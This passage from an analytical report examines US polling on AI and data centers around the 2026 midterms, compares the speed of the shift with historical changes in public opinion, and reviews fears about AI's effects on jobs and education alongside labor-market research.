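| New York Times and Siena, October | The most important issue for their vote, in their own words | Less than 0.5% |
| Gallup, September | The country's most important problem, in their own words | 1% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% |
| Reuters and Ipsos, October | The country's most important problem | 3% |
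| NBC News, October | The country's most important issue | 3% |
| TrueDot, October | The most important of 15 issues for their vote | 3% |
| The Argument, May to June | Their top two issues | 6% |
| AP Voter Poll, November | AI data centers were "crucial" | About 25% |
| TrueDot, October | Data centers influenced their vote, after a yes-or-no question | 33% |
| NBC News exit poll, November | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote | 56% |
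| TrueDot, October | Data centers influenced their vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |

No more than 3% of people chose AI or data centers when they had to name one top issue. A majority could call the subject important when pollsters asked about it directly, because they didn't have to choose it over other issues. In the NBC exit poll, 90% also called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and 89% said the same of the cost of living.

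TrueDot's survey of 1,952 registered voters shows how much question wording matters. TrueDot asked a random half of the sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and 33% said they had. The 24-point gap is far larger than chance would produce between two groups of about 1,000.

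OpenAI paid for the survey and benefits if politicians think data centers don't lose them votes. That interest can't explain the gap, because TrueDot divided the sample at random. Even the 33% is a high estimate of how many votes the issue changed, because a loyal Democrat might truthfully say that data centers influenced their vote even if they would have chosen the same candidate without the issue.

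Mills reports that AI came last when Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, surveyed people on what drove their votes. But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Politicians could therefore find plenty of support for regulating AI even if few voters would reward or punish them for their position on it.

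### Did AI decide the midterms?

Christian Britschgi argued in Reason that the midterms were a data center election after all, citing the 56% in NBC's exit poll and the landslides in local votes. He also pointed out that nobody would have named data centers as their top issue in 2024, so 3% was a real increase.

Britschgi acknowledged one problem for his argument, which is that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. He suggested that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, which made it harder for Democrats to stand out. But if the candidates in a race agreed about data centers, the issue gave voters little reason to choose one over the other. Those Democrats may also have been running in harder districts, in which case the comparison is weak evidence of how much the issue mattered.

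Lundry called the midterms an affordability election, in which data centers were the part of the problem that voters could see and vote against. Britschgi likewise thought that anger over data centers was adding to wider anger about prices. TrueDot's survey offers some support for this, since higher electricity bills were the most common worry about data centers, though only 23% chose it.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Republican voters' behavior supports this. In the CBS exit poll, 62% of Republicans opposed a data center in their community, but *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reported that these Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Most voters who opposed data centers chose Democrats,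 but so did the country as a whole.

An earlier poll also provides little evidence that opposing data centers was a sure way to win votes. In May, Napolitan News (2026) asked voters to choose between a candidate who wanted to build new data centers and one who opposed them, and they split evenly. But these voters were unusually favorable to data centers. After hearing a short explanation of what a data center does, 49% favored having one in their community.

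Campaigns behaved as though AI mattered to voters. Gizmodo's *Report on Candidates for Office Finds AI Is More Talked-About Than Racism* describes a Washington Post count that found candidates in 40% of races listed AI and data centers as issues on their websites. Hashim and colleagues found that technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic ad spending. In August 2026, Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* based its case partly on such advertising and partly on the swing in public opinion. Neither directly measures how much the issue matters to voters. Ads show what strategists believe will work, and Reason notes that by early November operatives in both parties were telling the New York Post that messages against data centers were performing poorly.

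Super PACs set up to influence AI policy also campaigned, and had spent $72.3 million by November 6, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). About $44.4 million came from groups that want stronger safeguards or limits on AI companies, and $27.9 million from groups closer to the industry. All 11 candidates targeted by two of the anti-industry groups lost, but nobody can say how many would have lost anyway.

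AI could still have mattered in a close race. Hashim and colleagues point out that gun safety and abortion have never been top-five issues for most voters, yet the people who vote based on them can swing an election. A five-point win would have been a tie if 2.5% of voters had switched from the winner to the loser. That many people could easily vote based on AI without it ranking highly in any national poll.

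Data centers may have decided the Ohio Senate race. Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Republican Jon Husted by about five points after running ads that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". The CBS News (2026) exit poll found that voters who opposed a data center in their community favored Brown. But he also led by a wide margin among voters who thought the economy was doing badly, and many people probably belonged to both groups. To show that data centers decided the race, a pollster would have to find that, without the issue, enough Brown voters would have chosen Husted to change the result.

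## How the shift compares with earlier changes in public opinion

Testing whether a change in public opinion is unprecedented requires a record of how fast opinion has moved before. The American political scientists Page and Shapiro spent more than ten years compiling one. *Le public rationnel et la démocratie* (Page and Shapiro, 2001) describes their collection of more than 10,000 questions about government policy that pollsters asked national samples between the 1930s and 1991, including 1,128 that were repeated in identical words.

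### How fast opinion usually moves

On 58% of the repeated questions, opinion never changed by as much as six percentage points, which Page and Shapiro took as the smallest change they could confidently distinguish from sampling error. That share was higher for domestic policy questions (63%) than for foreign policy questions (51%).

Opinion changed 556 times on the remaining questions, and 44% of those changes were smaller than 10 points. Only 73 were at least 20 points, and 20 of those were at least 30 points. Thirteen of the 20 largest changes concerned domestic policy.

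Page and Shapiro called a change abrupt if opinion moved at a rate of more than ten points a year. By that standard, 58% of the foreign policy changes were abrupt, compared with 27% of the domestic ones. The domestic share amounts to about 80 abrupt changes across 703 questions, so at most about one domestic question in nine had one.

The ten-point standard is also easier to meet when two surveys are close together. A six-point change over seven months counts as abrupt, while a 25-point change over three years does not. Size and speed both matter when comparing earlier changes with those in AI polls.

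Page and Shapiro point out that pollsters tend to repeat a question when they expect the answers to have changed, so the collection probably makes opinion look more changeable than it is. But the political scientist Jason Barabas criticized the six-point cutoff for ignoring the actual sample sizes. A smaller change can be statistically significant in a large survey, so some of the 58% may have moved after all. This matters little for claims about record speed, which concern changes far larger than six points.

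The General Social Survey, which has interviewed American adults in person since 1972, shows a similar pattern. Smith's *Is There Real Opinion Change?* found that, across 137 series of attitudes in the survey, steady trends averaged 1.1 points a year and only 6% of them exceeded 2.5. Smith also looked for the fastest changes, of at least ten points in one year or 15 in two, and found 36 among about 2,600 intervals between surveys.

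Up to 12 of those 36 came wholly or partly from changes in the survey, such as a different order of questions. The fastest shifts in AI polling may also come partly or wholly from such changes.

### Earlier changes beside the AI polls

The table compares the main AI measures with earlier changes in public opinion. It gives no annual rate for changes that took two months or less, because the rise in President George W. Bush's approval after September 11, 2001, would work out to thousands of points a year.

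| Pollster or source, and opinion | Readings | Change | Time | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup (2001), approval of George W. Bush | 51% to 86% (Sept. 2001) | +35 points | A few days | Not calculated |
| Gallup, approval of George H. W. Bush | 58% to 89% (early 1991) | +31 points | About two months | Not calculated |
| Page and Shapiro, "hawks" on Vietnam | 73% to 51% (Feb. to Apr. 1968) | −22 points | About two months | Not calculated |
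| Smith, approval of Richard Nixon | 67% (Jan. 1973) to 25% (Feb. to Mar. 1974) | −42 points | 13 to 14 months | −36 to −39 |
| Change Research, oppose local data centers | 26% (Mar. 2025) to 65% (Apr. 2026) | +39 points | 13 months | 36 |
| Marquette, data centers' costs outweigh benefits, Wisconsin | 55% (Oct. 2025) to 78% (Aug. 2026) | +23 points | 10 months | 28 |
| Pew, more concerned than excited about AI | 38% (Dec. 2022) to 52% (summer 2023) | +14 points | Under 8 months | 22 |
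| Smith, belief in the quality of people in the military | 52.6% (1982) to 68.6% (1983) | +16 points | 1 year | 16 |
| Bentley and Gallup, AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) to 39% (2026) | +8 points | About 1 year | 8 |
| Pew, more concerned than excited about AI | 50% (June 2025) to 52% (June 2026) | +2 points | 1 year | 2 |
| Smith, support for desegregating social clubs | 41.9% (1977) to 69.0% (1991) | +27 points | 14 years | 2 |
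| Associated Press, support for nuclear energy | 55% (1989) to 45% (1999) | −10 points | 10 years | −1 |

The earlier cases all date from 2001 or before, so the table can't show whether the shift on AI stands out among changes in opinion over the past 20 years, such as those on same-sex marriage, Black Lives Matter or technology companies.

Under Page and Shapiro's rules, Pew's latest two-point rise would not count as a change, and Bentley and Gallup's eight-point rise would count as a gradual one. Pew's jump in 2022-23 and the changes in both data center series would count as abrupt. They are faster than anything on the list except the changes in presidential approval and in opinion on Vietnam.

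The fall in Nixon's approval rating is the closest match to Change Research's figures, similar in both size and speed, but it began from an unusually high level. Gallup's record of presidential ratings shows that the Vietnam peace agreement of January 1973 had just lifted his approval from 51% to 67%. Measured from 51%, the fall was 26 points, less than the rise in opposition to data centers.

Presidents' popularity is also a demanding comparison, because it is much less steady than opinion on policy. *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (Page and Shapiro, 1988) makes this distinction and adds that when views on a policy did change by 20 or 30 points, the change usually took many years. By that standard, a 39-point shift in 13 months is remarkably fast.

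The shrinking number of undecided voters accounts for almost none of the rise in opposition to local data centers since 2025. Page and Shapiro leave people with no opinion out of their graphs. With those people excluded here too, opposition still rose by nearly 38 points, from about 34% to 71% of voters who took a side.

They also warn, more persuasively, that the subject of a question can change while people's preferences stay the same. After a large increase in the defense budget, for example, more Americans may say the country spends too much on defense, even if they want the same amount as before. Something similar may have happened with data centers. A voter may have pictured an anonymous warehouse full of servers in early 2025 and the enormous project in the news a year later. Their answer could change without any change in what they would accept nearby.

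### Jumps, drifts and quick changes without one event

The fastest changes on record mostly followed dramatic events. George W. Bush's 35-point gain in approval was the largest Gallup had ever measured over a short period. His approval then reached 90% on September 21-22, Gallup's highest reading for any president. The previous record gain was his father's 18 points when the Gulf War began. Franklin Roosevelt gained only 12 points after the attack on Pearl Harbor, though he started from 72% and had less room to rise.

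Jumps of this kind tend to fade. Among the earlier surges in Gallup's record, the shortest lasted five weeks and the longest 41.

An event can also move opinion in two directions, depending on how people come to interpret it. In December 1967, nearly 60% of Americans with an opinion on the Vietnam War called themselves hawks, meaning they wanted a greater military effort. After North Vietnamese and Viet Cong forces launched the Tet offensive at the end of January, the share rose to 73%. Then politicians and commentators, including the CBS anchor Walter Cronkite, turned against the war, and by early April the share had fallen to 51%. Page and Shapiro call this 22-point fall in two months exceptional.

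Other changes in opinion have been much slower. Support for desegregating social clubs took 14 years, from 1977 to 1991, to rise 27 points, about as much as confidence in the military rose in a single year around the Gulf War. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says* (1999), support for nuclear energy fell ten points in the decade to 1999. Smith attributes many slow changes to younger, better-educated generations replacing older ones. That process is far too slow to explain much of a change that takes a year or two, such as the shift in opinion on data centers.

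Quick changes with no single event behind them seem to be rare. Smith attributed only four of his 36 fastest changes to longer trends, and he thought two of those were probably ordinary trends that sampling error had exaggerated. The other two concerned the military. Belief in the quality of its members rose by 16 points between 1982 and 1983, and support for a volunteer force over a draft rose by 14. Smith considered these changes real, partly because both continued in 1984 and confidence in the military was rising too.

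Opposition to data centers fits this pattern well. It rose from each of Heatmap's four surveys to the next, and Annenberg found a large increase among the same people within four months. No accident or attack happened between the surveys that would explain these increases. Alberto similarly contrasts the backlash with opposition to nuclear power, which the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl reinforced.

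Opinion changed without one large event, but a long run of news stories about local disputes, water and electricity bills could have had the same effect. Page and Shapiro studied 80 policy questions that pollsters had repeated within weeks or months, and compared the answers with what television news had broadcast in between. News coverage accounted for most of the short-term change, and reported statements by experts and commentators were associated with especially large shifts. Nobody appears to have repeated that analysis for data centers.

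Pew's 2022-23 jump is harder to classify because it reflects one event whose effects took months to spread. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks before the first of the two surveys, but most people encountered it or heard about it after that survey.

Bentley and Gallup's series doesn't fit any of these patterns, because its recent rise mostly reversed an earlier fall. Such reversals are uncommon. Page and Shapiro found short-term fluctuations in only 18% of the 173 questions that were asked often enough to check for them.

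### Nuclear power and wind farms

Polls on nuclear power go back far enough to test part of Alberto's claim that the backlash against AI grew faster than those against nuclear power and wind farms.

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviews more than 40 polls from the following months. In Harris polls, supporters of building more nuclear plants led opponents by 26 points before the accident and by one point shortly afterward. The lead shrank by 25 points, so either support fell or opposition rose by at least 12 or 13 points.

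Much of the support soon came back. The lead recovered to 19 points in August, disappeared in the autumn around the release of a presidential commission's report, and stood at 12 points in January 1980. By then opposition was only seven points higher than before the accident. The most serious accident in the history of American nuclear power changed national opinion less in nine months than a year of news changed opinion of data centers.

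Opposition lasted longer than that recovery suggests. Eugene Rosa, a sociologist at Washington State University, analyzed 26 years of polls for IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* and found that the public was about evenly divided after Three Mile Island, but that opposition to new plants grew strongly in the early 1980s. *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (Rosa, 2001) reports a March 1999 poll in which 60% opposed building more plants and 26% were in favor.

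The best comparison is with polls that asked people about a nuclear plant in their own community. In October 1978, five months before the Three Mile Island accident, Harris found 56% opposed and 35% in favor. Resources calls this a sharp reversal of earlier results. When CBS News and the New York Times repeated the question just after the accident, opinion had hardly moved. Local opposition to nuclear plants had therefore already grown sharply without an accident to cause it, which makes it a precedent for opposition to data centers.

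Rosa plots a national series on local nuclear plants from 1969 to 1986, but it combines surveys by different organizations and has only 12 readings, with none between June 1976 and October 1978. Even if nobody had opposed a local plant in June 1976, opposition would have risen by an average of 24 points a year to reach 56% in October 1978. Change Research's figure for data centers is 36 points a year. Alberto's claim therefore holds for the average rate over that period, but opposition to nuclear plants could have risen faster for a few months between the two readings.

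Loose comparisons between opinion on AI and opinion on nuclear power are especially risky because answers depend on how the question is worded. Resources examined 12 questions that paired building more nuclear plants with a statement about safety. Opposition varied by 40 points depending on how much reassurance the question gave, about as much as the whole change in Change Research's polls.

Nuclear power was also an older issue by 1978, while data centers were still new to most voters in early 2025. A fairer test would compare data centers with nuclear plants when the plants were equally unfamiliar, and Rosa's series begins in 1969.

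Alberto gives no polls tracking opinion of wind farms over time, so that half of his claim remains untested. He reports that voters in Heatmap's 2025 survey found a nearby data center less acceptable than a wind, solar, gas or nuclear facility, but a single survey can't show how quickly people turned against any of them.

### What remains of "unprecedented"

The Wall Street Journal's claim is wrong for opinion of AI in general. Pew's measure barely moved in the year before June 2026, and the eight-point rise that Bentley and Gallup found was too slow to meet Page and Shapiro's standard for an abrupt change. The earlier jump in Pew's measure was fast, but about 80 changes in opinion on domestic policy had met that standard by 1991.

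The evidence for an unusually fast shift is much stronger for data centers. In 1,128 repeated questions, Page and Shapiro found only 13 changes of 30 points or more on domestic policy, and these usually took many years. Change Research and Heatmap each measured a change that large in about a year. Both series come from the same company, so the exact size is uncertain. But the 23-point rise Marquette measured in Wisconsin would also have been among the largest changes in Page and Shapiro's collection.

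The polls support the claim that in 2025 and 2026, opposition to local data centers grew faster than American opinion on domestic policy has usually changed, without a single event triggering it. The evidence doesn't establish that this was unprecedented, since some of those 13 earlier changes may also have been quick, and local opposition to nuclear plants may have surged between surveys.

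## Fear of losing jobs

Well before 2026, most Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In 2024, 64% of adults told Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, and by June 2026 the share had reached 71%. Gallup's surveys with Bentley University ask about the next ten years. In those surveys, 75% expected fewer jobs before 2025, 73% in 2025 and 79% in 2026.

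The Quinnipiac University Poll recorded a much larger change. The share of adults who thought AI was likely to decrease "the number of job opportunities for people" rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Quinnipiac's figure started lower, so it had more room to rise. The wording may also matter, because opportunities shrink much faster than the number of jobs when employers stop hiring but keep their existing staff.

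Young adults' expectations changed the most. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 expecting fewer jobs rose 13 points in a year, from 62% to 75%, while the share expecting more jobs fell from 14% to 5%. Among people aged 45 to 59, the share expecting fewer jobs rose nine points, to 84%. The next table shows Pew's results on jobs alongside the change in its main measure of concern.

| Age group | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 | Change | Change in "more concerned than excited", 2024 to 2026 |
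|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 61% | 73% | +12 points | +16 points |
| 30 to 49 | 66% | 74% | +8 points | +4 points |
| 50 to 64 | 69% | 72% | +3 points | −9 points |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | +5 points | 0 points |
| All adults | 64% | 71% | +7 points | +1 point |

In 2024, adults under 30 were less likely than those aged 30 to 64 to expect job losses, but they have since caught up. Among people over 50, expectations about jobs worsened slightly while concern about AI stayed flat or fell, so people who become more pessimistic about jobs don't always become more concerned about AI.

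### How much of the new hostility could this explain?

By a rough calculation, growing fear of job losses could account for only about three points of the eight-point rise in the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 39% saw more harm than good and 79% expected AI to reduce jobs. Even if everyone who saw more harm also expected job losses, they would make up at most about half of the people expecting losses. If the extra 6% of the public who now expect losses were equally likely to see more harm than good, they would add about three points to that share.

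By the same calculation, growing pessimism about jobs could account for about eight of the 11 points by which the "more harm" share rose among adults under 30. In Pew's data, it could account for about nine of the 16 points by which young adults' concern rose after 2024. Both are more than half of the change among the young, but job pessimism could account for well under half of the national change that Gallup measured.

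Fear of losing jobs could have played a bigger role according to Quinnipiac's polling. The 14-point rise in the share of people expecting job losses could account for the entire 11-point rise in the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. The two national estimates differ so much because the pollsters found different increases in expectations of job loss.

All of these estimates assume that expecting job losses makes people hostile to AI. If some people came to dislike AI for another reason and then became readier to believe bad news about it, the true contribution of job fears is smaller. It could also be larger, because people who already expected job losses in 2025 may have started to think they would come sooner or affect them personally, which a question about whether jobs will disappear doesn't measure.

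Gallup's earlier surveys give another reason for caution, because they suggest that opinion of AI can change a lot with little change in expectations about jobs. Between 2023 and 2025, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell by nine points, while the share expecting job losses hardly changed.

### Other people's jobs and one's own

Far fewer Americans fear for their own jobs than are pessimistic about jobs nationwide. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked adults how worried they were that AI could cost them their job or reduce their hours. Twenty-nine percent were worried, 41% were not, and 30% were not working. Among workers, 29 out of 70, or 41%, were worried.

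In March, Quinnipiac found that 30% of employed adults were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete, up from 21% in April 2025. The 2026 margin of error for this group was 4.3 points. If the 2025 margin was similar, the margin for the change was about six points, so the nine-point rise is probably real. This rise is the best evidence that the fear has become more personal. Still, 48% were not concerned at all.

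Pollsters get very different results depending on whose jobs they ask about and what kind of loss they describe. In June 2026, Reuters and Ipsos found that 53% of adults worried about AI putting them or someone in their household out of work (Reuters, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work*, 2026). In August 2025, they had found that 71% were concerned that AI could put people out of work permanently (Ticong, *New Poll Finds 7 in 10 Americans Fear AI Job Loss*, 2025).

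| Pollster and date | What respondents expected or feared | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and Bentley, 2026 | Fewer US jobs within ten years | Adults | 79% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Fewer US jobs within 20 years | Adults | 71% |
| Reuters and Ipsos, August 2025 | People permanently out of work | Adults | 71% |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Fewer job opportunities | Adults | 70% |
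| Annenberg, June to July 2026 | A negative effect on employment and jobs | Adults | 58% |
| Reuters and Ipsos, June 2026 | Job loss for themselves or someone in their household | Adults | 53% |
| Annenberg, February to March 2026 | Loss of their own job or hours | Workers | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Their own job becoming obsolete | Employed adults | 30% |

No pollster in the table tested different wordings on random halves of one sample, so the differences can't be put down to wording alone. But Annenberg's summer question let people answer that AI's good and bad effects on jobs would be equal, and 23% did, which helps explain why its 58% is lower than the figures above it. Asking about a household also brings in retirees who worry about a working spouse or child. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a political science preprint, reports that answers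 about AI's economic effects vary with a survey's framing and the respondents' generation.

Young people are the most pessimistic about the job market but not the most worried about their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% of Generation Z expected fewer opportunities, the highest share of any generation, but only 26% of those with jobs were concerned about losing them to AI. Annenberg's figures work out to 33% of workers under 30 being worried, compared with 48% of those aged 30 to 49. Many young people have jobs they never meant to keep, so they may be more afraid of not getting a good job than of losing their current one, but neither pollster asked about that.

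White-collar and blue-collar workers were about equally likely to tell Quinnipiac that job opportunities would shrink (71% and 73%), but white-collar workers were more concerned about their own jobs (32% and 22%).

Fear for their own jobs can't explain why older people are wary of AI. Only 8% of adults aged 65 and over told Annenberg they were worried about their own job or hours, and nearly three-quarters were not working. Yet 59% of people that age told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI, the highest share of any age group. They may be worried about younger relatives' jobs, or about something other than work.

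### Knowing someone who lost a job to AI

Generation Lab polled 1,075 adults aged 18 to 34 from July 29 to August 4, and 27% believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI (Axios' *Youth poll*, 2026). In almost exactly the same week, YouGov surveyed 1,250 American workers for Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross. About 3% said they themselves had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% reported a promotion or advancement related to AI (SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted*, 2026).

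The 27% is easy to reconcile with research suggesting that actual job losses are rarer, though Axios presented the difference as a sign of suspicion and fatalism. If 3% of workers had lost a job to AI and those losses were spread at random, someone who knew just ten workers would have a 26% chance of knowing at least one who had.

Neither figure is a reliable count of job losses, because workers often don't know why they were let go. A freelance writer in New Jersey told Reuters she suspected AI had played a role in her job loss. The 3% is also small enough that careless or bogus answers could distort it. But a survey of workers may miss people who lost a job and haven't found another.

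Students were already reacting to AI in October 2025, before most of the layoffs that employers have blamed on it. Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers*, based on a survey that month, reports that 42% of bachelor's degree students had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing their major because of AI, and 13% had changed it for that reason. Among students pursuing associate degrees, which usually take two years, the figures were 56% and 19%. The students came from an opt-in panel, and some may have been drawn toward a field that uses AI rather than frightened away from another.

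### Layoffs and predictions

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. According to its *Challenger Report* (2025), employers attributed 54,694 cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2025, compared with about 17,000 in the two years before that. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that cost-cutting and AI were the top two reasons employers gave in October 2025.

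Employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts from January to November 2026, 160% more than in the same months of 2025, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese report on the firm's data. The monthly count varied widely. AI was the reason employers cited most in March, for 15,341 cuts (Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*), and again in May, for 38,579 of 97,006 cuts (CME Group, 2026). After a quiet October, employers attributed another 20,992 cuts to AI in November.

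Those numbers are large enough to make the news, but in a workforce of roughly 160 million they amount to fewer than one job in a thousand in 2026. Employers announced 692,510 cuts for all reasons, 41% fewer than the year before, according to the latest *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). Some of the announced cuts are years away. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

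Employers' explanations may not be accurate either. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* points out that an executive can take more pride in blaming AI for a layoff than in admitting to having hired too many people after the pandemic. But a false explanation can affect public opinion as much as a true one if people believe it.

Some executives have also made alarming forecasts. In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*). *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) quotes several others. Larry Fink of the investment company BlackRock worried that the graduates of 2026 could face their highest unemployment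 rate in years. But Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense", and Sam Altman of OpenAI said AI had displaced fewer jobs so far than he had expected.

The timing of these events fits some of the polls. Amodei's prediction and the October 2025 layoffs came between Quinnipiac's two surveys, which recorded the steepest rise in expected job losses. In Napolitan's polling, the "bad for America" answer rose 12 points between July and December 2025, a period that also includes the layoffs.

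It fits others badly. Half of the increase in young adults' concern since 2024 had happened by June 2025, when employers had blamed AI for few layoffs and Amodei's prediction was only weeks old. The share of people expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country also did not rise between Annenberg's two surveys, although the large wave of layoffs in May 2026 fell between them. Annenberg didn't repeat its questions about jobs, so its surveys don't show whether the layoffs increased fear of unemployment without changing that broader judgment.

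### What AI has done to employment so far

Researchers have found no large loss of jobs across the economy. The unemployment rate was 4.1% in October 2026 (Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). An analysis by Yale's Budget Lab that month found no clear effect of AI on employment (EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, 2026). Researchers disagree mainly about young people starting their careers.

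The strongest evidence that AI is hurting young workers comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated their study with data on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, through June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and compared how employment had changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The shortfall had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

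This gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people rather than laying them off. That may be why it is hard to see in layoff counts, and why few young workers fear losing the jobs they have.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not say that AI caused the gap. Exposed and less exposed occupations had sometimes diverged before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data, which over-represent large firms. Other researchers cited by Brookings found that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT, and linked the decline to rising interest rates. Remote work is another possible cause, because it may make employers less willing to train beginners (Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults*, 2026).

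Fairlie and Wu found no jump in unemployment among recent graduates in summer 2026. Using the government's monthly household survey, they compared June, July and August with the same months in earlier years, because graduates' unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher in summer. They also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking. Even with them included, unemployment had not risen significantly from previous summers or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees.

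A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), found that among new graduates from the college majors most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

These findings conflict less than they seem. A computer science graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a shop counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's data. The same graduate is missing from the exposed occupations that Brynjolfsson and colleagues track, and has lower earnings in the Census data. If many graduates are in that position, young people have good reason to be gloomy about their prospects even while their unemployment rate looks normal.

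## Worries about children and education

The Wall Street Journal reported that parents feared AI would undermine education and harm children's mental health. These are separate worries that can involve different children, such as a student who may learn little because a chatbot writes every essay, and a lonely teenager who is harmed by a chatbot but never uses it for school. Several pollsters have repeated questions about AI and learning, but hardly any have repeated one about children's safety, so it is much easier to tell whether the worry about learning has grown.

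### Harm to learning

In Quinnipiac University polls, the share of adults who said AI would do more harm than good in education rose from 54% in April 2025 to 64% in March 2026, while the share expecting more good than harm fell from 32% to 27%. The ten-point rise is more than twice the margin of error for the change, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Among people who gave an opinion, the "more harm" share rose by about eight points for both education and day-to-day life. But in April 2025, a majority already expected harm in education, which was not yet true of day-to-day life.

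Other questions also suggest that the worry about learning predates the 2026 backlash. In that first survey, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 83% of adults were concerned that AI would diminish the youngest generation's ability to think for themselves, including 54% who were very concerned. Quinnipiac repeated some questions in 2026 but not this one, and the figure had little room to rise.

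In 2024 and 2025, PDK International, an association of educators, asked the public the same questions about AI in schools (*CTE Programs, Student Belonging, School Safety, and Addressing Teacher Shortages are Priorities*, 2025). Support for teachers using AI to prepare lesson plans fell from 62% to 49%, and support for students using it for homework fell from 43% to 38% (Education Week, 2025). PDK changed pollsters between the two surveys, which may explain part of the fall. The second survey took place in June 2025, almost a year before the Journal's article.

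The Annenberg Public Policy Center found a milder view in summer 2026, when 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on "education and skill-development" over the next ten years, 29% expected a positive effect, and 25% expected equal good and bad effects. Quinnipiac didn't offer that last option. Among people who took a side, 58% of Annenberg's respondents and 70% of Quinnipiac's were negative, so the missing option accounts for about half of the 24-point gap between the polls' negative shares. Annenberg's mention of skills may explain some of the rest, because it also covers adults who use AI to learn something for work.

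Young adults, who had been in school most recently, were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on education. In Annenberg's survey, 51% of adults under 30 expected a negative effect, compared with 44% of those aged 30 to 49 and 29% of those 65 and over. Teenagers have similar doubts. Among the 354 teenagers in Pew Research Center's *Teens and AI Topline* (2026) who expected AI to be bad for society, the most common main reason was overreliance and the loss of critical thinking or creativity, at 34%, ahead of job loss at 25%.

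In the Bentley survey, Gallup found that the share of Americans rating AI better than people had grown for only one task, helping students with homework or studying. That share rose slightly, from 26% in 2023 to 29% in 2026, and Americans still rated AI below people on every task. The rise doesn't contradict the worry about learning, since a tool that is good at homework makes it easier for students to avoid doing their own.

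The table collects the questions on learning and parenting that pollsters asked more than once. The earlier YouGov readings come from *Do you think that AI will generally have more of a positive* (2025), *Do you think it is a good idea or a bad idea* (2025) and *Do you think that artificial intelligence (AI) generally will improve or worsen* (2026). The later ones come from YouGov's *Parents of children under 18 are more likely to say parents should*. The school parents' answers come from the *End of School Year Survey*, which Morning Consult ran for EdChoice, a group that promotes school choice.

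| Pollster and population | Answer | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDK, adults | Support teachers using AI for lesson plans | 62% (2024) | 49% (June 2025) | −13 points |
| PDK, adults | Support students using AI for homework | 43% (2024) | 38% (June 2025) | −5 points |
| Quinnipiac, adults | AI will do more harm than good in education | 54% (Apr. 2025) | 64% (Mar. 2026) | +10 points |
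| YouGov, adults | AI will worsen the education of children born this year | 46% (Feb. 2026) | 51% (spring 2026) | +5 points |
| YouGov, adults | AI will have a negative effect on parenting | 42% (Sept. 2025) | 47% (spring 2026) | +5 points |
| YouGov, adults | Asking AI for parenting advice is a bad idea | 52% (Sept. 2025) | 50% (spring 2026) | −2 points |
| EdChoice, school parents | Support AI in the classroom | 55% (Nov. 2025) | 60% (spring 2026) | +5 points |

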